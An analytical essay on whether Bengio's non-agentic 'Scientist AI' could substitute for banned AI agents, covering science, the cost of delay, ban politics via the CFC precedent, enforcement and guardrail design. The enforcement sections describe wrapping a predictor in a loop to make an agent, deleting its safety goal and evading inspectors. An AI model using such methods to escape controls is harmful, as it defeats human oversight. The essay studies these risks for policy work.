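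Most of the choices on Gwern's list don't require the kind of agent that worries Bengio. Halving the range is a calculation that a person with a thermometer can follow. Scientist AI's experiment generator would use the same idea to choose measurements in harder cases. The list also includes attention, the mechanism by which a network concentrates on parts of its input, and AlphaFold uses it just as agents do. The claim that an agent can imitate any tool doesn't show how large the agent's advantage is. It also concerns what an agent could do for its user, while Bengio worries that a capable agent might do something else.

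Some of Gwern's examples are harder to answer. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional strength by studying human games and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Scientist AI could also practise on simulated cases, but the rules of Go are known exactly, while a model of a living cell will contain errors that more practice inside the model won't reveal. Gwern also discusses a robot arm learning to grip, which needs a long run of attempts, each improving on the one before. If people had to approve and carry out every attempt, it would take far too long. Scientist AI is therefore likely to fall furthest behind agents in fields like robotics, where progress comes from rapid trial and error.

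Critics of Scientist AI also object that a system which only observes can't learn what causes what. Suppose patients with an inflamed gut often carry a certain bacterium. The bacterium may cause the inflammation, or the inflammation may help the bacterium grow. If both theories imply the same pattern in the records, more records of the same kind have an information gain of zero. Giving patients a drug that kills the bacterium would help distinguish the theories. If the inflammation would subside 90% of the time under the first theory and 10% under the second, this test has an information gain of 0.53 bits, the same as the tissue test.

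So the critics are right that somebody often has to intervene, but the AI needn't be the one to do it. Choosing studies by information gain would itself favour the drug trial over another survey. In an ordinary drug trial, the statistician who works out the effect doesn't hand out the pills, and this doesn't make the causal knowledge any worse. The scientific literature also records the results of a vast number of past interventions. It remains uncertain whether a learned model would represent causes correctly. *Towards World Models in Biomedical Research* calls assessing this a critical problem for systems that also choose experiments by simulating their results.

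Recent evidence on how well agents do science is mixed, but in mathematics it strongly favours them. Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A ban that stopped this work would be a real loss, and Scientist AI has not produced comparable results.

But mathematics suits agents unusually well. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, point out that a computer can check a candidate solution almost immediately and at negligible cost, while a biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The time saved by removing people from the cycle depends on how long each test takes. If an experiment takes 60 days and a scientist takes two more to approve the next one, removing the scientist shortens the cycle by about 3%.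 If a machine can test an idea in an hour, the same two days of human review make each round 49 times as long. Human control therefore adds little time in medicine, at least until robots make the experiments much faster.

Zitnik and colleagues expect AI to reason over days or months and to learn from delayed, noisy results, and they don't conclude that biomedicine can do without agents. But like Bengio and colleagues, they leave the choice of experiments to scientists.

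Agency also seems to help less with finding good questions than with answering them. Chandra and colleagues write that autonomous agents have yet to make a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, despite their skill at calculation. In the researchers' experience, current agents lack physicists' taste in problems and are poor at switching to a related, easier question when the first proves too hard. The researchers say that they can't quantify this and that others may have had different experiences.

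*AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of how well AI comes up with scientific ideas, provides similar evidence. Letting an agent control its own literature search tied its hypotheses more closely to existing work but made them no more original by the benchmark's measure. A second result is less favorable to Scientist AI. *AgentIdeaBench* also tested having models simulate what a proposal would predict before committing to it, which is close to how Scientist AI would use its world model. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance after correction for multiple comparisons, and picking the best of three ordinary attempts did at least as well with the same amount of computing.

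On this evidence, we would lose a lot in mathematics and robotics by giving up agents, and probably less in medicine and other fields where experiments are slow. Scientist AI would be less useful than a safe agent, but it could recover part of the loss.

### The price of waiting

How much that part is worth depends on how much people lose under a restriction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to estimate this loss in years of life. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 62 million people die every year, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He counts only the interests of people alive today.

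In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The second figure is how long they would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever. If an immediate launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. Even if Scientist AI gave everyone another 20 years, the acceptable risk would still be almost 96%.

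Better medicine matters more if developers can delay launching the system. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Better medicine would make waiting less deadly, so it should lengthen the best delay.

A stripped-down version of his model makes the effect visible. Let m be the yearly death rate and p(t) the risk of catastrophe if the launch comes after t years. Someone alive today then has this chance of surviving until a successful launch:

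S(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

A death rate of 2.5% a year matches the 40 years of remaining life. If the risk starts at 20% and falls as p(t) = 0.2 × e^(−0.1t), with t in years, a person's chance of living until the launch and surviving it is highest if the launch is immediate. If better medicine halved the death rate, the best date would be about six years later, when the risk would have fallen to 11%. The calculation leaves out the value of life before the launch and any preference for benefits that come sooner.

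Halving the world's death rate would be hard for Scientist AI. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce mortality quickly, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. A non-agentic system would face the same obstacles. In a more detailed model, he also finds that the best pause grows only modestly even if mortality falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old. One reason is that he expects most safety progress to come soon after developers have a system ready to launch. The other is that he discounts future benefits by 3% a year, and at 1.5% the best pause is longer.

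Much smaller improvements would still be worth having, even from a poor substitute for agents. If Scientist AI prevented 1% of deaths worldwide, beyond those that other legal tools would prevent, it would save about 620,000 lives in each year of the restriction. Nobody knows whether it could do so.

Bostrom's argument is a reason to keep restrictions short, and he warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. But it also supports Scientist AI if governments impose a long restriction anyway. The greater the benefits lost in a year of delay, the more valuable it would be for Scientist AI to provide a tenth of them. Someone who thinks that agents would bring few benefits has much less reason to care about a substitute. However, the biggest gains Bostrom has in mind may require superintelligence, and a ban on superintelligence would also cover a superhuman Scientist AI.

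Not everyone accepts this way of weighing delay. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom himself stresses in an introductory note that the paper leaves out important considerations, including how the timing affects the risk to humanity's survival as a whole. If future generations count, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive today, and even a very long delay can be worthwhile for a modest reduction in that risk. On that view, the medical benefits of Scientist AI during a restriction are still real, but they matter much less than any effect it has on whether the restriction holds.

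## Does having a substitute make a ban easier to pass and keep?

Bengio and colleagues expect countries to give up agents more readily if they can keep many of AI's benefits. The dilemma's fourth premise rules this out by assuming that Scientist AI doesn't change the chance that governments pass a restriction and then keep it. Even a small change in that chance would matter a lot. In the earlier example, raising the ban's chances by one percentage point was worth about as much as Scientist AI's whole expected benefit under the ban.

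### How a substitute could change the politics

A ban on agents imposes losses. AI companies lose a product, their customers lose labour-saving software, and states lose whatever military or economic lead they hoped to gain. A substitute that makes up part of these losses should weaken opposition to the ban. Suppose a government values the avoided risk at R and the lost benefits at C, and a substitute would restore a share s of those benefits. The government gains from a ban if

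R > (1 − s) × C

Suppose a government values the risk avoided by a ban at 80 and the benefits lost at 100. It would reject the ban without a substitute. A substitute that restored 30% of the benefits would cut the loss to 70, and the government would accept the ban. If the substitute restored only 10%, the loss would be 90 and the government would still reject it. A government that valued the avoided risk at only 20 would accept the ban only if the substitute restored more than 80% of the benefits. A mediocre substitute can therefore persuade only governments that were already close to agreeing.

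Once a ban is in force, a substitute can also make cheating less attractive. Suppose a company could earn $100 million by secretly selling a banned agent, and regulators have a 50% chance of catching the company and fining it $160 million. The expected fine is $80 million, so cheating is profitable. But if the company could earn $30 million by selling the same customers a legal alternative, switching them to the agent would bring in only $70 million more, which is less than the expected fine.

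A substitute deters cheating best when it does the same job as the banned product, so that the two compete. If they had different customers, the company could sell both. Even if regulators also shut down its legal business when they caught it, the expected penalty would be half of $190 million, or $95 million, and cheating would still be profitable.

File sharing, for example, has continued despite prosecutions around the world. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg attributes a recent slowdown in file-sharing innovation to competition from cheap and convenient streaming services. People can stream much the same music and films, so they have less reason to break the law. Even so, Sandberg finds that innovation is still rapid in hidden networks for sharing information.

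### Speeding up the safer technology

This reply to the dilemma is based on differential technology development, the idea of influencing the order in which technologies arrive. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes delaying technologies that increase a risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Some risk-reducing technologies are substitutes, which provide the same benefits with less risk. Others are safety technologies, which modify the dangerous technology, or defensive technologies, which protect people from it without changing it.

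Scientist AI would be a substitute for agents when it helps doctors choose experiments, and closer to a safety technology when it works as a guardrail on an agent. Only the first use could compensate anyone for a complete ban on agents.

Sandberg, a co-author, thinks that speeding up good technologies may be politically easier than slowing or banning bad ones. Researchers welcome new funding and fight cuts. This is a reason to expect support for Scientist AI but not for a ban, since a government could fund Scientist AI without ever restricting agents. Sandberg also warns that established industries often try to block their competitors. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban. Companies that have invested heavily in agents might lobby against Scientist AI in the same way.

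His survey of past bans suggests that they tend to work when few people want the technology, when it needs large and visible infrastructure, or when a single authority can decide and enforce. Most countries ban human reproductive cloning, and he thinks the ban has held simply because there is so little demand. A good substitute could reduce demand for agents, but it would not make data centres easier to find or reduce the number of countries that have to agree.

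In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes blocking systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, while allowing "tool AI" that stays under human control. He would cap the computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ operations and limit how fast models can run. Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they were not at fault. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could apply for ordinary liability instead.

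A capable and general Scientist AI would presumably count as passive, so its developers would face less legal risk than developers of an equally capable agent. This would give companies a financial reason to switch if Scientist AI were good enough to sell.

Aguirre argues that society "may lose surprisingly little" by giving up autonomous general AI. He expects tool AI to remain an enormous industry and to speed up medicine and physics by helping human scientists, although he accepts that some cures will take longer. If he is right, existing tools and assistants can already substitute for the banned agents, and Scientist AI should be credited only with any additional political support it wins for the ban.

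A substitute might win some support for a ban because, as Aguirre admits, very capable general systems are hard to keep from becoming autonomous. One remedy he suggests is an "oracle" that avoids questions about what to do, and Scientist AI is an attempt at something similar. Still, he doesn't expect substitutes to create the political will for a ban. He expects industry to oppose any regulation that has real force, and he thinks a widespread desire to stop will probably take either intense advocacy or a serious disaster.

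### What voters already want

American voters seem to need little persuading that AI should slow down. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of 5,119 adults surveyed in February said AI was advancing too quickly, while 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. A YouGov (2026) survey that ended on 1 June found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents also thought AI was advancing too quickly.

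*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a similar result from an October AP-NORC poll. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. A Fox News poll had found the same priorities in late 2025, when eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

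People who want AI to slow down may still reject a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances from AI and worried about jobs. In principle, Scientist AI suits these views well, because it could keep some of the scientific benefits while a ban removed the agents most likely to replace workers.

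None of these polls compared support for a ban with and without a safer alternative, so the central claim, that a substitute makes people more willing to accept a ban, remains untested. A direct test would describe the same ban to two random halves of a sample and tell only one half that non-agentic AI for science would stay legal. A sample as large as Pew's would usually be enough to detect an effect of five percentage points.

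Companies and governments may be a bigger obstacle to a ban than voters. PauseAI, which campaigns for a global halt to frontier AI development, argues in *Theory of Change* that most people already want AI to slow down. It blames the lack of a pause partly on companies and countries that want the profits and power of being first. If PauseAI is right, Scientist AI would have to make a ban more acceptable to companies and governments, because winning over more voters would achieve much less.

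### Which came first with CFCs

Something like this happened with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, though the public wasn't pressing hard for it. A few months later, Americans ranked ozone depletion only fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, according to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*. The attitude of a few chemical companies seems to have mattered more than public pressure.

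The earliest bans on CFCs covered uses that already had cheap substitutes. In 1977 the US Congress voted to ban CFCs in aerosols by the following year, and pump sprays could already do the same job. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) calls such steps practically costless. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a freeze on other uses of CFCs in 1980, industry blocked it.

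Refrigerators and air conditioners needed new chemicals. Chemists had known suitable molecules on paper for decades, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). Manufacturers gave up around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. The prospect of a substitute had not been enough to produce a wider ban, and manufacturers had little reason to finish developing one without a ban.

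In 1986 DuPont broke with the rest of the industry, backed international limits on the growth of CFC emissions and revived its research. The Montreal Protocol, adopted a year later, required a 50% cut by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont then spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

Dugoua measured the treaty's effect by comparing the number of patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes with the number about other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. She found that the treaty increased patents by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method, which weights the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes' earlier record, gave smaller increases of 135% for patents and 180% for articles. Patents rose gradually after governments signed, whereas they should have jumped immediately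 if companies had been hiding finished substitutes. Cheaper substitutes then made it easier for governments to agree on a complete ban, which they did in amendments of 1990 and 1992.

Dialogue Earth interprets the same history differently, arguing that DuPont backed regulation only because it had something to sell. It notes that in 1980 the company patented a way to make the leading substitute. It also quotes Karen Litfin, who wrote a book on ozone policy, comparing the problem to the chicken and the egg.

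The two accounts are largely compatible. A promising but unfinished substitute helped DuPont accept a modest treaty. That treaty made it worthwhile to finish the substitute, which then made a stricter treaty possible. Luck probably mattered too. Ronald Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his own administration to approve the agreement.

Scientist AI is roughly where CFC substitutes were in 1980, known in principle but unproven at scale. The comparison suggests that governments could adopt a modest limit on agents before Scientist AI is ready, and that the limit would encourage companies to develop it. Scientist AI would then matter most when governments tried to tighten the limit.

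The chemical industry's history also shows the danger of wanting a substitute too badly. Companies rushed to expand production of HCFCs, a group of replacements that damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do. Falkner writes that industry and officials largely ignored warnings that HCFCs might themselves need regulation. A government eager to offer a substitute for agents might likewise approve Scientist AI before anybody had shown that it was safe.

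### Buyers want agents

The owner of a refrigerator doesn't care which fluid keeps it cold, but a business that wants an agent to run its accounts will notice if it gets a system that only estimates probabilities. Bengio conceded in an April 2026 interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the world is "demanding and building" agents with goals.

The table gives a rough judgement of how far Scientist AI would compensate each group for a ban on agents.

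| Group | What it would lose | What Scientist AI would restore |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Revenue from automating work | Little, unless they sold Scientist AI themselves |
| Businesses that buy agents | Cheap labour for routine tasks | Little |
| States | A possible military and economic lead | Some, through better research and forecasts |
| Researchers and patients | Faster discoveries | A larger part, especially where experiments are slow |

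The groups with the strongest reasons to fight a ban would recover the least of their losses from a substitute. Aguirre says companies hope to capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labour. They would also welcome better medical research, but it wouldn't replace that income.

Bengio's answers to the problem do not help much under a complete ban. A guardrail would have no agents to check. The safe agent he hopes to build would be a far better substitute for buyers, but the ban would cover it too. That agent could make a restriction more popular only if the law allowed agents whose developers had proved them safe, as the licences he proposed to the Security Council would. The substitute would then be an agent itself, though one that depended on earlier work on Scientist AI.

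Opposition could still weaken if one company expected to profit from the change, as DuPont did. DuPont made CFCs and could also lead the market for their replacements. LawZero is a non-profit with no agent business to give up, so its success would not automatically give any large AI company a similar financial interest in the change.

Wiblin suggested to Bengio that a company losing the current race might bet on Scientist AI in the hope of leaping ahead. Bengio found this plausible, though neither had a particular company in mind. A company that did this would have good reason to lobby for limits on its competitors' agents. Bengio thinks fierce competition keeps the leading companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods, so they have less reason to try Scientist AI.

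### Could the promise delay a ban?

A promised substitute might also give politicians an excuse to put off fighting a powerful industry, since safe AI could make the fight easier in a few years, or unnecessary.

The CFC case offers some evidence for this worry. Falkner found that many companies that used CFCs were slow to react to the Montreal Protocol because they assumed that chemical producers would find substitutes or that governments would give them enough time. But the treaty already existed by then, so their slowness doesn't show that the hope of a substitute delayed it. DuPont's early research may even have brought the treaty forward.

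The net effect on the chance of a ban depends on how likely Scientist AI is to be ready in time. Suppose, for illustration, that governments have a 20% chance of passing a lasting ban now and, if they fail, a 10% chance of passing one later. Their overall chance is 28%. Now suppose that the promise of Scientist AI lowers the present chance to 15%, while a working system would raise the later chance from 10% to 25%. If the system has a 50% chance of being ready in time, the overall chance rises slightly, to about 30%. If it has only a 30% chance of being ready, the overall chance is about 27%, slightly lower than it would be without the promise.

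With these numbers, the promise breaks even at about a 35% chance that Scientist AI will be ready in time. The real threshold would be higher, because somebody might build a dangerous agent before the later ban. According to 80,000 Hours, critics already fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. In the original version of *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink and colleagues argued that promoting safer technology can still help late in the spread of a harmful one. This is more plausible for a pollutant, which countries can phase out gradually, than for an agent that has escaped human control.

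The promise of Scientist AI doesn't seem to have stopped people from demanding limits so far. *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (The News International, 2026) reported in September that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a slowdown in advanced AI, with support from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk. Bengio said that he could see "the public moving" and that governments were getting close to acting quickly. LawZero was still developing Scientist AI at the time, although Canada and Germany had announced up to C$300 million in funding for it. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026) reported that more than 400 scientists called in October for an international body to record failures to contain AI systems.

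Incidents drove much of this pressure, including the hack of Hugging Face that summer. People evidently don't need a working substitute to ask for limits. This counts against any claim that a restriction requires Scientist AI, though Scientist AI could still make one more likely. The events of 2026 are also weak evidence against the worry about delay, since Bengio had been promoting Scientist AI for more than a year and was among those demanding action. The evidence is weak because most voters have probably never heard of Scientist AI.

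Calling for a slowdown is also much easier than passing a law. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump resisted the calls because he feared China would gain an advantage. Scientist AI would do little to calm that fear unless it gave the United States some of the power the country expected to get from agents.

Pressure from frightening incidents can fade. Concern about ozone declined in the early 1980s, when the science looked uncertain and a new US administration opposed regulation, and manufacturers abandoned their research on substitutes. Governments that banned agents after a series of incidents would have to defend the ban through quiet years, when voters could see its drawbacks more easily than the disasters it prevented. By then, a working Scientist AI could be providing new medicines and better forecasts every year. It might therefore do more to keep a ban in force than to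 get one passed.

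## Does permitting Scientist AI make a ban harder to enforce?

A ban that permits Scientist AI may win more support, but it also gives evaders a powerful system to build on. If enough of them turned it into an agent, the ban would fail more often than if Scientist AI didn't exist, making Scientist AI worse than redundant. As the earlier example showed, even a slightly weaker ban could cancel out the system's direct benefits.

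### From predictor to agent

Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent, and in April 2026 Bengio told 80,000 Hours how little this takes. The user asks how likely each available action is to achieve a goal, and the answers amount to a policy, a rule for choosing what to do in any situation. For a goal g, a situation c and possible actions a, the rule is

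next action = the a with the highest P(g achieved | c, a)

Suppose a company wants a discount from a supplier. A short program lists 50 possible emails and uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to get the discount. It sends the best one, adds the supplier's reply to its description of the situation, and repeats the process. Together, the program and the predictor behave like an agent seeking a discount, even though the predictor doesn't have that goal and the program has no built-in knowledge of suppliers.

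An agent built from Scientist AI might be clumsy. Wiblin pointed out to Bengio that a year or two earlier, AI models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page, and needed a lot of extra training to become good at acting. Bengio replied that developers could train Scientist AI on records of what agents did and what happened next. A regulator could require developers to leave such records out of a permitted system's training data. That would probably make the system a worse guardrail, though this would hardly matter under a complete ban on agents. Leaving the records out might not help much, since ordinary text also describes what people do and what happens next.

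The mathematical case for Scientist AI's safety doesn't cover agents that users build from it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous by itself. To cause the kinds of harm the paper considers, a predictor would have to give many wrong answers that all served the same plan, and nothing in training rewards it for the consequences of its answers. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of possible predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, a fraction of 10^(−20,000) would make all 10,000.

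This argument doesn't apply to the discount-seeking program, which doesn't need the predictor to give wrong answers. The program searches for whatever achieves the goal, and accurate predictions make the search more effective. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers neither deliberate misuse nor agents built on top of the predictor.

### The agentic Scientist AI

The safe agent that Bengio hopes to build would choose its actions in the same way, but with a safety goal alongside the user's. Suppose one action has a 90% chance of achieving the user's goal and a 30% chance of causing harm, while another has a 70% chance of success and a 1% chance of harm. If success and harm are independent, the first action has a 63% chance of achieving both goals and the second has a 69% chance. The agent would choose the second action, but without the safety goal it would choose the first.

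The same neural network would choose actions and serve as the guardrail, depending on the question it is given. Bengio proposes this because a separately trained agent could learn to find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly accepts. Developers who train both can keep the agent away from cases in which the guardrail's predictions are uncertain. He told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics would then protect against the agent pursuing harmful goals of its own, provided the goals were too difficult for a randomly initialised network to achieve by luck.

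The proof that Bengio and colleagues published in July covers only the predictor, and they leave a safety case for agents built on it to future work. The public description of the project also does not yet fully reflect the plan. In a 2026 conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio still presented a non-agentic system as the safer path and gave monitoring untrusted agents as an example of its use.

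The dilemma assumes that Scientist AI, the alternative to agents, is not itself an agent. The new plan changes this by including an agentic version. If the law allowed agents with good enough guarantees, businesses could legally use that version, and it would be much harder to argue that a working restriction makes Scientist AI unnecessary.

Allowing it would also give evaders an even easier starting point, since the system would already be able to act. Bengio concedes that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to "fend for yourself". In the example with two actions, they would only have to delete the safety goal from the question.

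### What inspectors would have to check

A ban on all large models is comparatively easy to check, because inspectors only have to find out whether anyone is training one. If the law permits some large models, inspectors also have to find out what kind each one is and how people use it.

Suppose 1,000 organisations run Scientist AI legally and ten of them secretly use it as an agent. Suppose also that an audit flags 90% of those ten and 5% of the others. It will flag nine cheats and about 50 innocent organisations, so only about 15% of the organisations it flags will be cheating. Under a ban on all large models, inspectors wouldn't need this audit, because running the system at all would be illegal.

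An exemption would also shorten the time in which inspectors could catch an evader. If they visit at random, r times a month on average, the chance of at least one visit during a violation that lasts t months is

1 − e^(−rt)

If inspectors visit at random, once a month on average, someone who secretly trains a large model for six months has a 99.8% chance of being visited during that time. But if the training is legal because Scientist AI is exempt from the ban, and the only illegal step is running the model as an agent for two days, the chance of a visit during those two days is about 6%. Uranium enrichment poses a similar problem, because a country that enriches uranium for power stations has already done much of the work of making bomb material. The exemption makes less difference if evaders already have powerful models from before the ban, since they could skip the six months of training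 anyway.

These drawbacks must be weighed against any political support that the exemption wins. A ban that is less likely to hold can still be the better choice if it is sufficiently more likely to pass, because the overall chance of a working ban is the chance that it passes multiplied by the chance that it then holds. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban on all large models has a 25% chance of passing and an 80% chance of then holding, or 20% overall. If an exemption for Scientist AI raised the chance of passing to 30%, the chance of holding could fall to about 67% before the overall chance dropped below 20%. If the chance of holding fell to 60%, the overall chance would be 18%, a level at which Scientist AI did net harm in the earlier example.

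### Defining agency in law

To exempt Scientist AI, a legislature would have to define what makes a system an agent. Critics of the 2025 paper have a good example of why this is difficult. Suppose somebody trains a network to grade chess moves by quality. Bengio and colleagues would normally count this as non-agentic, because it looks like a classifier. But if a simple program plays whichever move gets the highest grade, the network and program together are a chess-playing AI, which Bengio and colleagues count as goal-directed. The network is identical in both cases, and the only difference is whether people treat its outputs as classifications or as moves. A law based only on the network couldn't permit the classifier and ban the chess-playing AI.

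One reply is that the law should depend on how developers trained the network. Rewarding a system for what happens in the world, especially over long periods, selects outputs for their effects, while rewarding only accuracy on past data does not, regardless of how people later use the answers. Scientist AI should pass this test, since Bengio and colleagues require it to learn from a fixed dataset. An inspector with full access to the training code and records could check how a system was trained far more easily than whether it "has goals".

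This test would exclude most of today's agents but not the discount-seeking program, because the predictor inside it would pass. So the law would also have to cover the software around the predictor. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes current agents as fixed language models connected to a computing device by software called a harness. It defines a policy as the strategy that determines an agent's next action in a given context, without mentioning goals.

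A ban on every system with a policy in this sense would cover the program, but arguably thermostats as well. It would also cover the guardrail, which Bengio calls "kind of agentic" because it decides whether to let an action through. Legislators would need further limits, such as how capable the predictor may be and which actions the software may take without a person's approval. Any such limits would be somewhat arbitrary, since agency comes in degrees. Speed limits are arbitrary too, but police can measure a car's speed, and nobody has a comparable way to measure agency.

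### Controls on a permitted system

Fornasiere and colleagues write that access to LawZero's Scientist AI will have to be restricted and regulated, though they are optimistic that two rules may be enough for a safe public version. Users could ask only about facts, and they couldn't ask about the behaviour of agents, including people. The second rule is meant to block questions such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD.

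It would also block the discount-seeking program, which has to ask how a supplier will react. More importantly, it would hinder anyone trying to build an agent that manipulates people. But a program that ran a chemical plant could still ask whether opening a valve would lower the pressure, because that is a factual question about physics. The rules would therefore stop only some kinds of agent. They would also prevent legitimate research on human behaviour, unless some users had wider access.

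Another copy of Scientist AI would reject questions whose answers seemed likely to cause serious harm, but this filter could miss a plan made up of harmless-looking steps. Bengio and colleagues recognise that many acceptable answers could have a larger combined effect, and they mention a running budget for total risk as one remedy.

The operator could also limit how many questions a user can ask each day. With a limit of 200, a program that asks about 50 options before every action could take only four actions a day. The same limit might be plenty for a doctor with one puzzling patient. A laboratory that wanted to score thousands of possible experiments would need a special licence, and inspectors would have to watch it more closely.

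All of these controls depend on who has the model's weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Anyone with a copy could run the model without filters or limits, so a licensed operator would have to keep the weights on secure machines and only let users send questions. It couldn't release the model openly, the way Google DeepMind released its cyclone model. Inspectors would also need to see the operator's records, because the operator could easily ignore its own rules. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that would include independent verification and operational controls.

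Ordinary language models already pose the same problem. Bengio and colleagues note that even a model trained only to predict human text can pursue a goal if a program puts the goal in its input and acts on its output. If a ban on agents left capable language models legal, inspectors would already have to tell assistants from agents, and Scientist AI would only be one more model to check. It might be easier to inspect, because its designers want any agency to sit in separate code that people can read. Companies train current models to act, so part of the models' agency is in the weights, where inspectors can't easily see it.

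How much Scientist AI would help people evade a ban depends on how much better it is than the other models they could use. If it were no more capable than the chatbots that remained legal, it would give them little new, but it might also have little advantage for science. A law that stopped ordinary assistants from becoming more capable, but let Scientist AI improve, would make Scientist AI more valuable to science and the most attractive model to steal or misuse.

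### Where the objection is strong

The objection is strongest when the alternative is a cap on computing power for every model. Inspectors would only need to measure computation to enforce such a cap, but an exemption for Scientist AI would also require them to judge the purpose of each large training run.

Governments could keep most of the cap's simplicity by exempting specific sites rather than a type of AI system. A treaty could allow a few jointly run sites to train a large Scientist AI and apply the cap everywhere else. Inspectors would then need to do the difficult audits only at those sites. Insiders and thieves would still be a danger, as would the power held by whoever controlled the sites. Bengio wants a coalition of governments to share control of advanced AI under a treaty with verification, so that no single member can take over.

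The objection is much weaker if a ban on agents leaves capable language models legal, unless Scientist AI is far more capable than they are. It is weaker still under a licensing system, where regulators have to examine every powerful model anyway. They could ask for a predictor's training records, but an agentic Scientist AI would also need a safety case, which its designers have not yet provided. If the law limited only what deployed agents may do, permitting Scientist AI would make almost no difference to enforcement. For example, a rule that software may not move money without a person's approval would apply equally to agents running on Scientist AI and agents running on a chatbot.

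## If restrictions fail, does Scientist AI stop nothing?

Restrictions may come too late or not at all. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) told fellow researchers that he did not expect sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies were asking for it. If he is right, the most important premise of the dilemma is the third, that once somebody builds dangerous agents, the outcome is just as bad with Scientist AI as without it.

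A safe system in one laboratory does not prevent another from building a dangerous one. But some companies that build agents also want to keep them under control, and the guardrail is meant for those companies.

### How the guardrail decides

Bengio and colleagues described a three-step procedure for a guardrail in 2025. Suppose an agent that maintains a hospital's computers proposes to install a software patch, and the hospital's safety rule forbids it to endanger patients. The guardrail first generates several plausible interpretations of the rule, since "endanger" could mean injuring patients, switching off equipment they depend on or delaying their treatment. It then estimates the probability that installing the patch would violate at least one of these interpretations. If that probability is above a threshold that people have chosen, the guardrail blocks the patch.

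Counting a violation of any one interpretation makes the guardrail cautious. Suppose the three interpretations have a 70%, 20% and 10% chance of being what the hospital meant, and the patch has a 0.1%, 4% and 10% chance of violating them. The weighted average is just under 1.9%, so a guardrail that compared this average with a 2% threshold would allow the patch. The chance of violating at least one interpretation is 10% or more, so the proposed guardrail would block the patch. The hospital could then ask a person to decide or fall back on a simpler system. This approach also causes more false alarms, and a guardrail that treated far-fetched interpretations as plausible would block nearly everything.

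In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues define the risk more precisely. They compare the probability of harm if the system releases an output with the probability if it withholds the output:

Added risk = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Raising the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 gives an added risk of about 2.3, which a threshold of 1 would block. A harm that would happen anyway adds no risk. The comparison assumes that withholding is the safe choice. Withholding an answer to a question is often safe, but a hospital that leaves a security hole open all night may be in more danger than one that installs the patch. The operator of an agent therefore has to choose a safe default action in advance.

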